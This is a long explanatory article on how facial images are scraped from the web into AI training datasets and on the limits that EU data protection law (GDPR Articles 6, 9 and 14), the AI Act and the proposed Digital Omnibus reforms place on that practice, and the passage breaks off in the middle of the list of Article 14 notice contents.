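# Scraping faces from the internet for AI training: transparency duties and the ethical and legal limits

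## How photographs of faces become AI training data

Developers of face recognition software and image generators take many of their training photographs from the web. In a process called web scraping, a program visits pages, copies the pictures it finds and saves them in a dataset. Many of these pictures are facial images, meaning ordinary photographs or video frames in which someone's face is visible. A person can end up in such a dataset without posting anything, because friends, employers, newspapers and sports clubs post pictures too. Collectors rarely tell the people pictured. How the law treats this practice depends a good deal on what the collector computes from a face, what it stores and what it deletes.

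### From a holiday album to a dataset

Suppose Ana goes on holiday with a friend, who posts three hundred pictures, some of them showing Ana, in a public album on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The friend publishes them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them on stated conditions. Ana has no Flickr account. Researchers at the University of Washington collected photos of hundreds of thousands of people into a dataset in roughly this way, and they documented each step.

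One route by which photographs of faces became AI training data began in 2014, when Yahoo and several partners published an index of Creative Commons material on Flickr. The index, described in *YFCC100M* (2015), covered about 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos uploaded between 2004 and 2014. Adam Harvey explains in *Creative Commons Biometrics* (2022) that the main file listed each picture's web address, username, tags, licence, camera and sometimes location, but did not contain the pictures themselves.

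Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, then worked through the whole list to build a collection called MegaFace 2. They skipped accounts with fewer than 30 photos because they wanted several pictures of the same person. Sixty machines ran a face detector, which locates faces in a picture without identifying them, and saved each face with a thin margin around it. After 15 days the researchers had 40 million faces from 130,154 accounts.

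Training a model to tell people apart requires knowing which faces belong to the same person, but the researchers did not know Ana's name. They therefore grouped faces one account at a time, assuming that nobody appears in two accounts or twice in the same photo. Software turned every face into a list of numbers, linked faces whose lists were close, and treated each linked group as one person. The researchers dropped groups of fewer than three faces. If Ana appears in three of her friend's pictures, she can become an "identity", a folder of her face derived from an account she does not own. On test faces of people whose identities were already known, the grouping was about 98% pure. The finished set had 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 supposed people.

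A single photo with someone in the background may be enough to put their face in a dataset, depending on how the collector selects faces. For the original MegaFace, described in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) took every face larger than 50 by 50 pixels. They welcomed group photos because the faces in one almost certainly belong to different people. In *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) kept only the largest face in each photo, which would usually exclude a bystander.

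Other collectors start from names. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced a dataset called CASIA-WebFace, calls crawling faces at random and then annotating them "nearly an impossible mission". But the film site IMDb already pairs names with pictures. Zhu and colleagues took about four million names from IMDb and from Freebase, a public knowledge base, and downloaded up to 200 Google image results for each.

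Some collectors of face photographs use the word "celebrity" loosely. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft project, ranked a million "celebrities" by how many web documents mentioned them, and more than 90% had fewer than 30 mentions. Someone who had one small film part years ago could be on a list like that.

Once a dataset is public, other people download it, clean it and release it under a new name. Harvey traces two other face datasets, DiveFace and TinyFace, back to MegaFace. Researchers cleaned MS-Celeb-1M to make a smaller set called MS1MV2, and Zhu and colleagues used a model trained on MS1MV2 to begin cleaning their own collection. After several makers withdrew their datasets, Harvey found copies on file-sharing networks and in new code repositories.

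### Face templates and how software compares them

The list of numbers in the grouping step is a face template, which researchers call an embedding. A neural network computes it from a cropped face and is trained to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person, even when the light, angle or haircut differs. Zhu and colleagues used 512 numbers per face. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and software can generally compare two templates only if the same model produced both.

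The usual comparison is cosine similarity. If each template is scaled to length 1, software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The score runs from −1 to 1. With templates of only three numbers the sum fits on a line:

- (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) give 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.
- (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

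With a threshold of 0.7, the software classifies the first pair as a match and the second as two different people. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 when they checked whether two folders held the same person. They merged the folders if the score was above 0.7 and deleted the smaller one if it was between 0.5 and 0.7.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and no value is neutral. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The operator decides how often the software may wrongly match two strangers (the false match rate), sets the threshold that achieves this, and accepts that the software will miss some true matches as a result. The US standards institute NIST reports its visa and border test results at one false match per million comparisons. At that rate, one search against 100 million strangers would return about 100 wrong people, so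 Dai and colleagues put the requirement for large searches at one in 100 million or lower.

### Three places the photograph can end up

A facial recognition database is built to identify people. For each face, the operator stores a template, which is a numerical description of the face, and normally something that leads back to the person, such as a name, a copy of the picture or the address of the page it came from. The operator can discard the rest of the photograph. When a client submits a new picture, the software computes its template, compares it with every stored one and returns the closest matches. Clearview AI sells searches of this kind over faces scraped from the web. The database need not contain a person's name, because a link to a friend's online album may be enough to identify them if the captions name them.

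Face searches used to work badly at scale. In the 2015 MegaFace tests, algorithms that scored above 95% on an older, much smaller benchmark found the right person among a million strangers only 35 to 75% of the time. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best result on MegaFace had reached 99.9% by 2019.

To train a face recognition model, the collector keeps cropped faces sorted into folders, one per person, and discards most of the scenery. Training adjusts the model until pictures from one folder give similar templates and pictures from different folders give dissimilar ones. The developer then ships the model without the folders, so it holds no list of people. Given a new picture of a person, it produces a template but no name.

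A face recognition model performs slightly differently on people in its training data than on strangers. Dai and colleagues took a trained model and removed from its test set the people who also appeared in its training data. The share of missed matches rose 3.6 times at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the model retains a statistical trace of the people it was trained on, but this trace does not let anyone look a person up.

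The folders are far more revealing. Guo and colleagues linked each person in MS-Celeb-1M to a knowledge base entry with their name and profession. Even when folders have no names, anyone who has them can run a recognition model over the pictures to make a searchable database. The builders have already done most of that work. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman computed templates for all 40 million of their faces to sort them, and Zhu and colleagues processed their 260 million faces three times with successively better models. Making a training set can therefore involve computing templates of everyone in it, even when only the pictures are published.

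The best-documented example of a general image collection behind an image generator is LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for images with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for screen readers. It downloaded these images and discarded tiny ones and those with almost no text. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, to remove poor matches. The filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion image-text pairs and left 5.85 billion.

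A picture on a friend's travel blog described as "Ana on the beach at Naxos" had a fair chance of surviving the filtering, while one described as "IMG_4032" probably did not. The pipeline never sorted pictures by person.

LAION again published a list of web addresses, captions, image dimensions and a few automatic scores. Developers training on it must fetch the pictures from the original sites. Ana is identifiable in the list if the caption names her or the link still works. The generator trained on it keeps neither captions nor links, and it is unlikely to learn to draw her on request from one picture among billions. Repeated copies of a picture make this more likely, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

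A picture can also move from one of these uses to another. Schuhmann and colleagues mention researchers who used a subset of their general collection to train models specifically on faces.

### The main collections, past and present

Before 2007, face researchers mostly photographed volunteers, often with consent forms and payment. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) used existing news photographs to get the variety of everyday pictures. An earlier project had automatically matched the faces to names in the captions and got 77% of the labels right, and Huang's team cleaned up the result by hand. The set is small, and 4,069 of its 5,749 people appear only once, but it became the standard test.

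Face datasets then grew quickly, partly because companies had private ones that nobody else could use. Zhu and colleagues list a Google set of 200 million images and a Facebook set of 500 million. IBM created Diversity in Faces for a different reason, to address the skew in existing sets. Merler and colleagues showed that Labeled Faces in the Wild was 77.4% male and that one set of faces across age groups was 94.6% lighter-skinned. Their dataset contained nearly a million Flickr faces with measurements of facial distances and symmetry, skin colour, and predicted age and gender. This attempt at fairness meant measuring more strangers' faces in more detail, and it later led to lawsuits against IBM.

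| Collection | Year | Size | Where the pictures came from | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2007 | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | News articles on the web | Huang and colleagues |
| MegaFace | 2015 | About 1 million faces, at least 690,572 probably of different people | Flickr | Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | Web pictures of listed names | Guo and colleagues |
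| Diversity in Faces | 2019 | 0.97 million faces | Flickr | Merler and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | Pages in Common Crawl | Schuhmann and colleagues |

Face recognition models are typically trained on large web-scraped collections, Dai and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Their examples include WebFace42M, the cleaned version of WebFace260M, with 42 million faces of two million people; Glint360K, with 17 million images; and MS1MV3, with 5.2 million. MS1MV3 is still in use although it derives from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft withdrew. The collections also overlap. Dai and colleagues flagged 88.6% of the identities in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M.

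*Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) documents duplicates, badly cropped faces and images of the same person split across several labels in the face dataset MS1MV3. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses four other face datasets, WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace, and acknowledges that the original collectors gathered all of them "without individual consent".

Computer-generated faces are an alternative to scraped photographs, and some models trained on them now match or beat models trained on CASIA-WebFace, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025). However, the generators themselves were usually trained on scraped faces, such as those in CASIA-WebFace.

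For image generators, the LAION organisation has replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, a set of about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the original. Researchers were still building new training sets from Re-LAION-5B in 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that around 60% of the samples from the most common sites in a rival collection, DataComp's CommonPool, came from sites that restrict scraping. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) separately audits a web-scraped collection for privacy problems.

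### What a Creative Commons licence settles

Several of these collectors relied on Creative Commons licences, and YFCC100M's creators advertised the list as "free and legal to use". However, the licence comes from the friend who took the holiday photograph and owns its copyright. The friend can let strangers copy and republish the picture, but cannot consent on Ana's behalf to a company measuring her face.

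Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, agrees. In March 2019, a day after NBC News reported on IBM's dataset, it wrote in its statement *Use and Fair Use* that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". It also noted that fair use, a US copyright exception, allows some copying whatever the licence. A stricter licence might therefore not have kept the friend's album out.

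Collectors did not always respect the copyright terms either. Harvey examined the photos of people in COCO, a widely used Microsoft-backed image set. Of the 57,245 under Creative Commons licences, over 99% required credit to the photographer, and none received it. Harvey also warns that adding the credit would put a real name next to biometric data. This is a serious problem for self-portraits, because the photographer is also the person pictured. In Ana's case the credit would name her friend, which is less direct but still a good clue to who she is.

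Creative Commons licences are still confused with consent. *Beyond Real Faces* treats FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces, as a significant step towards data acquired with consent, but Harvey lists it among the sets that relied on Creative Commons licences to take pictures from Flickr.

Any claim Ana has of her own comes from data protection law. In the European Union, this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people regardless of who owns the copyright. The United Kingdom has its own version. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. National data protection authorities investigate complaints and can issue orders and fines. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the EU's authorities together and issues joint guidance, and its *Biometrics* page lists guidelines on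 video devices and on police use of facial recognition. One photograph can have several controllers. Where the GDPR applies to them, the publisher of the list, the laboratory that cropped the faces and each company that later trained on them would each be responsible for what they did with Ana's picture.

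## When European law allows training on scraped faces

A company that wants to train a model on Ana's holiday picture needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for any personal data. The GDPR also forbids the use of special category data, such as information about health or religion and some biometric data, unless an exception in Article 9 applies. If the picture counts as special category data, the company also needs one of these exceptions. AI developers often argue under Article 6 that their interest in training outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Article 9 has no such general balancing test, so companies that collect faces have an incentive to argue that it does not apply to them.

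### Is the photograph special category data?

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person, such as facial images and fingerprints. Article 9(1) forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". This prohibition therefore applies only if the controller processes the data for that purpose, even though data can meet the definition just by making identification possible.

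Not every portrait is biometric data, even though facial images are among the examples. Under Recital 51, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, processing photographs "should not systematically be considered" processing of special category data. Photographs become biometric data only when someone processes them "through a specific technical means allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person. The album that Ana's friend posted is therefore not biometric data, and neither is a plain copy on a researcher's disk. A face template is biometric data because it results from technical processing and lets software tell Ana from other people. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has the same definition and prohibition.

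A facial recognition database clearly falls under Article 9 of the GDPR because its operator stores templates to identify people, even if it leaves out their names. The AI Act separately bans building such databases through untargeted scraping.

Training an image generator usually falls outside the biometric part of Article 9. CLIP, the model LAION used to check captions, turns pictures into lists of numbers, but those lists describe the whole scene, and nobody needed to know whether two pictures showed the same person. The biometric part would apply if a developer ran face matching on the collection, for instance to find every picture of one actor.

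Training a face recognition model is the disputed case, because making the training set involves computing face templates, but the developer has no interest in who the people pictured are.

The argument that Article 9 does not apply starts from the words "for the purpose of", which legislators chose instead of forbidding all processing of biometric data. On this view, a developer's purpose is to adjust a model. Ana's folder may be labelled only with an arbitrary number, nobody uses it to find her, and any identification happens later, when a customer runs the finished model on new pictures. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices, adopted in 2020, give this view some support. In one example, a shop uses cameras to guess customers' age and gender and choose advertisements for them. The EDPB placed this outside Article 9 as long as the system does not create templates that single people out.

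The best counter-argument comes from the same guidelines. If the shop wants to recognise a customer who comes back, so that it can continue the advertising, the EDPB regards this as unique identification from the start, even if the shop never learns the customer's name. Sorting scraped faces into one folder per person is very similar. The argument is stronger still where the collector began with names, as Zhu and colleagues did, because comparing templates helps to confirm that a picture found under a name shows that person.

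Even the training step comes close to identification. In a common method, the software keeps a reference list of numbers for each person in the training set. For every picture, it checks whether the model's template is closest to the right person's list and adjusts the model if it is not. With WebFace42M, this means picking one person out of two million each time. But the developer already knows the right match, so nobody learns anything new about Ana, and the developer discards the reference lists after training.

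The case for applying Article 9 therefore looks strong for the sorting stage and reasonable, though weaker, for the training. But no ruling discussed here deals with face templates, and a developer could make a serious textual argument for the narrow reading.

### Photographs that reveal ethnicity, health or religion

A photograph can fall under Article 9 because of what it shows, even if nobody has measured the face in it. Article 9(1) also covers data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or membership of a trade union, as well as data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. A picture can show a headscarf, a wheelchair, a Pride march or the colour of someone's skin.

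The Court of Justice of the European Union has read this part of Article 9 broadly in two rulings. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner counted as processing special category data, because a reader could infer sexual orientation from it.

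Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, arose from a German competition case against Meta, which collected information about what its users did on other websites and apps, including dating sites and the sites of political parties. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

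Taken literally, these rulings would bring almost every collection of faces under Article 9, because most portraits reveal something about apparent ethnicity. There are reasons to doubt that the Court would go that far. Neither case involved photographs, and Recital 51 would have little point if every portrait were already special category data. Under the EDPB's video guidelines, footage of someone who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not sensitive in itself, but becomes so when it is processed to deduce something sensitive. However, those guidelines are older than both rulings, and a test based on what the controller means to deduce fits badly with the Court's view that the controller's aim is irrelevant.

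According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, a leaked version of the European Commission's 2025 reform would have limited special category data to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic directly. The Commission dropped this limit before publication, so data from which such a characteristic can only be inferred remain covered.

There is little doubt that some collections contain sensitive data. IBM's Diversity in Faces included measurements of skin colour. In a set of captioned pictures, such as LAION-5B, a caption may reveal what the picture doesn't show. A portrait captioned "Ana after her second round of chemotherapy" is health data on any reading. A collection of billions of captioned pictures almost certainly contains many like this, and under the rule on bulk collection a few are enough to create a legal problem for the whole set.

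### The exceptions in Article 9

Article 9(2) lists the grounds on which a controller may use special category data. Four could matter to someone training on faces: explicit consent, publication by the person concerned, research and, through the AI Act, bias correction.

Explicit consent works when volunteers sign a form before being photographed, as in many datasets before 2007, but it fails for scraping. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) note that a scraper has no direct relationship with the people in its data and most probably cannot find and ask each of them. Finding people to ask them would itself mean identifying them. The guidelines add that putting data on an open web page is not consent to scraping, and neither is the lack of a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may collect from a website.

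Article 9(2)(e) permits the use of data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning by the person the data are about. This is much narrower than "publicly available". In C-252/21 the Court asked whether the person had explicitly intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. On a social network, this can depend on whether the user knowingly chose settings that opened the post to everyone. Ana's friend posted the album, so the exception does not cover Ana, however public the friend made it. The same goes for any picture of her that someone else posts.

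If Ana had posted a picture of herself at a Pride march on an open page, a scraper could argue that she had made public what the picture reveals. That argument would be weak for a face template. In its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the EDPB took the view that publishing a photograph does not also publish the biometric data that software can extract from it. A scraper also usually cannot tell from a page whether the person who posted a picture is the person in it. Even when the account is known, as it was for MegaFace 2, that does not establish which face is the owner's.

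The research exemption in Article 9(2)(j) requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned, so the answer varies between countries. German law, for example, lets researchers use special category data without consent if the data is necessary for the research and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people in the data. But researchers generally need consent to publish personal data, except in some work on contemporary events. A German laboratory might therefore be able to study a set of scraped faces but not put it online for others to download, which is how face datasets have usually spread.

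It can also be unclear whether a company's work counts as research. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of May 2026 in the ongoing negotiations to reform the GDPR, would add a definition. Research would have to be autonomous and independent, aim to add to society's general knowledge and produce verifiable results, though it could also serve a commercial interest. A controller's description of its own work as research would not be enough. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M might have met this test as a published benchmark, but a private training set for a product would be less likely to.

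The last of the four exceptions comes from the AI Act, which classes systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk. As first adopted, the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

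In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening this exception through a new Article 4a, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission wanted to lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exception would also have covered organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to keep strict necessity and to limit the exception to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm.

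The regulators got the strict necessity standard they wanted. The law firm Legance (2026) reports that negotiators for Parliament and the member states confirmed the stricter standard in May. Parliament then adopted the amendment by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert, *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*). The member states gave their final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

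A developer could use this exception to find out whether its model misses more matches among darker-skinned women, and to fix the fault. That requires a limited set of faces labelled by skin colour or ethnicity, not millions of strangers' pictures for general training, and a developer would struggle to show that an ordinary scraped collection was strictly necessary. Diversity in Faces would also have conflicted with the Act's original conditions, which barred a provider from passing the sensitive data to anyone else, because IBM made the dataset for other researchers to use.

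### Legitimate interest under Article 6

Even if Article 9 does not apply, or one of its exceptions does, a controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6. For private companies that scrape the web, this is usually legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB considers the other bases generally less likely to apply. Legitimate interest applies only if the controller or a third party pursues such an interest, the controller needs the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

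An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB has accepted building a conversational assistant and detecting fraud as possible examples. Checking travellers against their passport photographs could presumably qualify too. Collecting faces because they may be useful one day would not qualify, nor would collecting them for a database that the law forbids.

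Necessity means that the controller has no equally effective but less intrusive way to reach its goal. The EDPB mentions narrower collection, pseudonymised data and synthetic data as alternatives. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, achieves little here because the face itself identifies the person. Computer-generated faces are a more serious alternative. They can already match a scraped set like CASIA-WebFace, so a developer who wants to scrape a set of similar quality has to explain why. A developer who wants the performance that comes from 42 million real faces can still argue that nothing else is equally effective, but this argument gets weaker as synthetic faces improve. The developer of an image generator has to justify keeping recognisable faces when it could blur them or leave those pictures out.

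The third condition is a balancing test. According to the EDPB, factors that can weigh against the controller include people's loss of control over their own data, a feeling of surveillance that may make them censor themselves, and deepfakes. Sensitive data, children's data and very large indiscriminate collections also weigh against the controller. So does the difficulty of removing personal data from a model after training, which the EDPB counts among the main consequences of scraping for generative AI.

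Much then depends on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The EDPB generally considers this more likely when people have made the data visible to everyone themselves. In one of its examples, a person uploads data to an open platform that does not forbid scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so the person can expect AI training. In another, the platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training, so its users could not reasonably expect it. Many of the pictures in CommonPool came from sites that restrict scraping, which would count against anyone relying on that collection.

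The collector's position is weaker in Ana's case than either example suggests. She uploaded nothing, and the pictures in the YFCC100M list date from 2004 to 2014, when few people could have expected a stranger's holiday album to be used to train an image generator. The EDPB accepts that people may now be aware of reuse by third parties, but not that they can always expect it for every purpose and every kind of data.

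If the balancing test goes against the controller, safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires can sometimes change the result. The EDPB suggests leaving out pages that require a login, deleting unnecessary personal data quickly, and letting people object before collection starts.

None of the EDPB's worked examples is about faces, but two are similar enough to help. In the first, a company that gathers many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and takes no measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company that did the same with portraits would probably fare no better. In the second, the developer of a text generator generally can rely on legitimate interest. It uses only freely accessible sources whose authors manifestly published the content, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and problematic output, makes it easier for people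 to exercise their rights, and names its sources. Someone who scrapes photographs fails the first condition whenever the person in the picture did not post it.

### The search engine argument

Even a careful developer can end up with sensitive pictures. The EDPB admits that a scraper often cannot tell whether it has collected special category data until afterwards. On a strict reading of Article 9, this makes almost any broad scraping unlawful. To avoid this result, the EDPB turns to a 2019 ruling about Google.

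In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), four people asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage of a politician, and others concerned a former role in the Church of Scientology and criminal proceedings. Such links involve sensitive data. A search engine that covers the whole web cannot avoid them or ask everyone for consent, so applying Article 9 strictly would have made web search illegal.

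The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for listing the sensitive page when somebody searches for the person's name, but not for putting the page online. The prohibition therefore takes effect through a check that the operator makes when the person asks it to remove the link.

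The EDPB reasons that this "can be relevant" when a developer collects special category data by accident while scraping the web for AI training. It insists that the ruling is not a general exemption and helps only with similar processing in similar circumstances. A developer must assess each case against four conditions:

1. The processing has relevant similarities to what a search engine does.
2. It includes special category data only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose.
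3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how far, the data include special categories, and therefore to prevent their collection.
4. The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to stop the sensitive data from spreading.

A footnote defines "incidental and residual" processing as processing that the controller does not intend to carry out, but which will happen to some extent despite measures to prevent it. The term therefore does not cover processing by a developer who takes no such measures.

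The fourth condition carries most of the weight, because the EDPB spells out a minimum list of duties under it:

- Before collection, the developer sets precise criteria, filters out special category data and excludes kinds of website that typically contain them.
- After collection, it deletes any such data immediately or as soon as it identifies them. If someone asks for deletion and plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive, it must comply.
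- While developing the model, it prevents people from extracting sensitive data, tests resistance to privacy attacks and filters the output.
- Once the model is in use, it monitors the output constantly and tightens the filters when sensitive data appear. If methods for making a model forget specific data become reliable, it should consider them.

The developer must also check regularly that its measures work, keep up with better techniques, and be able to demonstrate that all four conditions hold.

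The analogy with search engines has weak points. A search engine links to pages that somebody else publishes and can quickly remove a link, whereas a developer copies the material, trains on it and cannot easily remove it afterwards. The EDPB requires "relevant similarities" without explaining which ones count. Its discussion of special category data also omits the later ruling in C-252/21, under which one sensitive item can bring a whole bulk collection under the special category rules. A court might well prefer that ruling.

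Other critics find the EDPB too demanding. In *GC and Others* the operator's duty began when somebody complained, whereas the EDPB wants developers to act before they collect anything. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting, with unusual candour, that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it. But it argues that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to these limits.

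### Can a face dataset be "incidental and residual"?

The developer of a face recognition training set almost certainly cannot claim that it collected special category data by accident, provided that face templates count as such data. It deliberately looks for faces, crops them and computes templates. It can also easily tell that the set contains such data, since every folder does. The duty to delete the data on discovery would empty the dataset. The developer would do better to argue that Article 9 does not cover training templates at all.

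The law is less clear for faces collected to train an image generator. The developer may compute no templates, and the only sensitive data may be what the pictures reveal. But some collectors want that information. FFHQ, for example, was advertised for its variety of ages and ethnic backgrounds. Once a collector selects pictures to include different ethnic groups, the ethnicity of the people shown is no longer incidental. This is awkward because a more varied training set is the usual remedy for a biased model, and the bias exception in the AI Act is too narrow to cover the whole collection.

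General image collections have the best chance of being lawful. Someone who gathers billions of pictures of everything is not looking for those that reveal a person's health or beliefs, such as a man in a hospital bed or a woman in a headscarf, and it is hard to know how many of them there are. But LAION's filtering would not have met a duty to screen such pictures out. A developer who starts from a list like LAION's today would have to add its own filters, delete the pictures they catch and test the finished model for faces it can reproduce.

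The draft guidelines also cover only generative AI and only scraping by private bodies, so they do not apply to face recognition training or to scraping by a public university. The EDPB also excludes organisations that scrape and hold datasets for others without intending to train models themselves, which could include the publisher of a list of image links. The GDPR still applies in all these cases, but the organisations involved cannot simply rely on the guidelines' search engine argument.

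The guidelines are not final either. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 and consulted on them until 30 October. In mid-November it still listed only version 1.0. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes major changes as unlikely, though it predicts some small but important clarifications.

### The proposed exception for AI

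In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 9(2)(k) would permit processing special category data to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards. A new Article 88c would confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. These GDPR changes are not law, and they are separate from the AI Act changes that took effect in July.

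The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, both agree to it. The Council announced a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament does not yet have one. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and that it aimed to settle its position in February 2027. Talks between the two institutions can start only after that.

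In the May text, the governments in the Council of the EU limited the Article 9 exception to "incidental and residual processing", the same idea as in the EDPB's draft. Developers would have to take measures against collecting sensitive data and erase any they found. If erasure proved impossible or took manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. They would also have to document and regularly test these measures. Cornelißen describes the October position in much the same terms.

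Under the May text, the exception would not apply where the special category data are necessary for the purpose of the processing. This would exclude face recognition developers if their templates count as special category data. The exception would give developers of image generators roughly what the draft guidelines offer, but in binding law and without requiring them to resemble a search engine. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) suggests that the measures in the guidelines could serve as a reference point for the safeguards.

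The May text might also affect the dispute over recognition training. One recital describes biometric identification as comparing biometric data against a database intended to determine who a person is. A developer could reasonably argue that a training set is not such a database, but recitals are not binding, and this one may be dropped in the negotiations.

The main argument for the exception is legal certainty. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the proposals because the current rules have proved hard to apply. This seems right about the problem, because any broad image collection will contain sensitive pictures, and developers can currently rely only on an untested analogy with search engines. Aura Salla, a conservative and one of Parliament's lead negotiators, makes an economic argument. According to Stroebele Romero, she believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies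 unless it allows them to use data. Some supporters of reform thought the governments had cut it back too far. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Truth on the Market complained in June that much of what remained had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that an exception for one technology breaks with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. EDRi, a network of European civil rights groups, urged legislators in *The Digital Omnibus* to delete the provisions on sensitive data or at least add much stronger safeguards. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a middle position in February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they asked for clarity on the scope of the Article 9 exception and saw no need for a separate rule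 on legitimate interest.

The rule on legitimate interest has been more contentious. In April the governments opposed it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but their October position includes a version of it as Article 88bis. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make processing personal data for AI automatically lawful. On Cornelißen's narrower reading, developers would still have to balance their interest against those of the people in the data. noyb also says that the article's safeguards, such as the right to object, already apply. If so, the article would give the developer some reassurance but add little protection for Ana.

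The Council vote does not show which governments wanted stronger privacy. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Estonia had objected to the AI rule, but Germany's main complaint, according to Cornelißen, was weak protection of trade secrets. Germany had also earlier proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR entirely. In Parliament, Salla has to agree on a text with the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, who said at a consumer group's event that she accepts no compromises on data protection.

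## The duty to tell people that their images were collected

People cannot object to a company using their photographs if they don't know the company has them. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to tell people about the personal data they hold on them, even if nobody asks. Article 13 covers data that an organisation gets directly from the person, for example through a form. Article 14 covers data from any other source, including photographs scraped from a website.

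### What the notice contains and when it is due

The full text of Article 14 is on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of laws. The controller has to give Ana:

- its identity and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one;
- its purpose and legal basis, including the legitimate interest it relies on;
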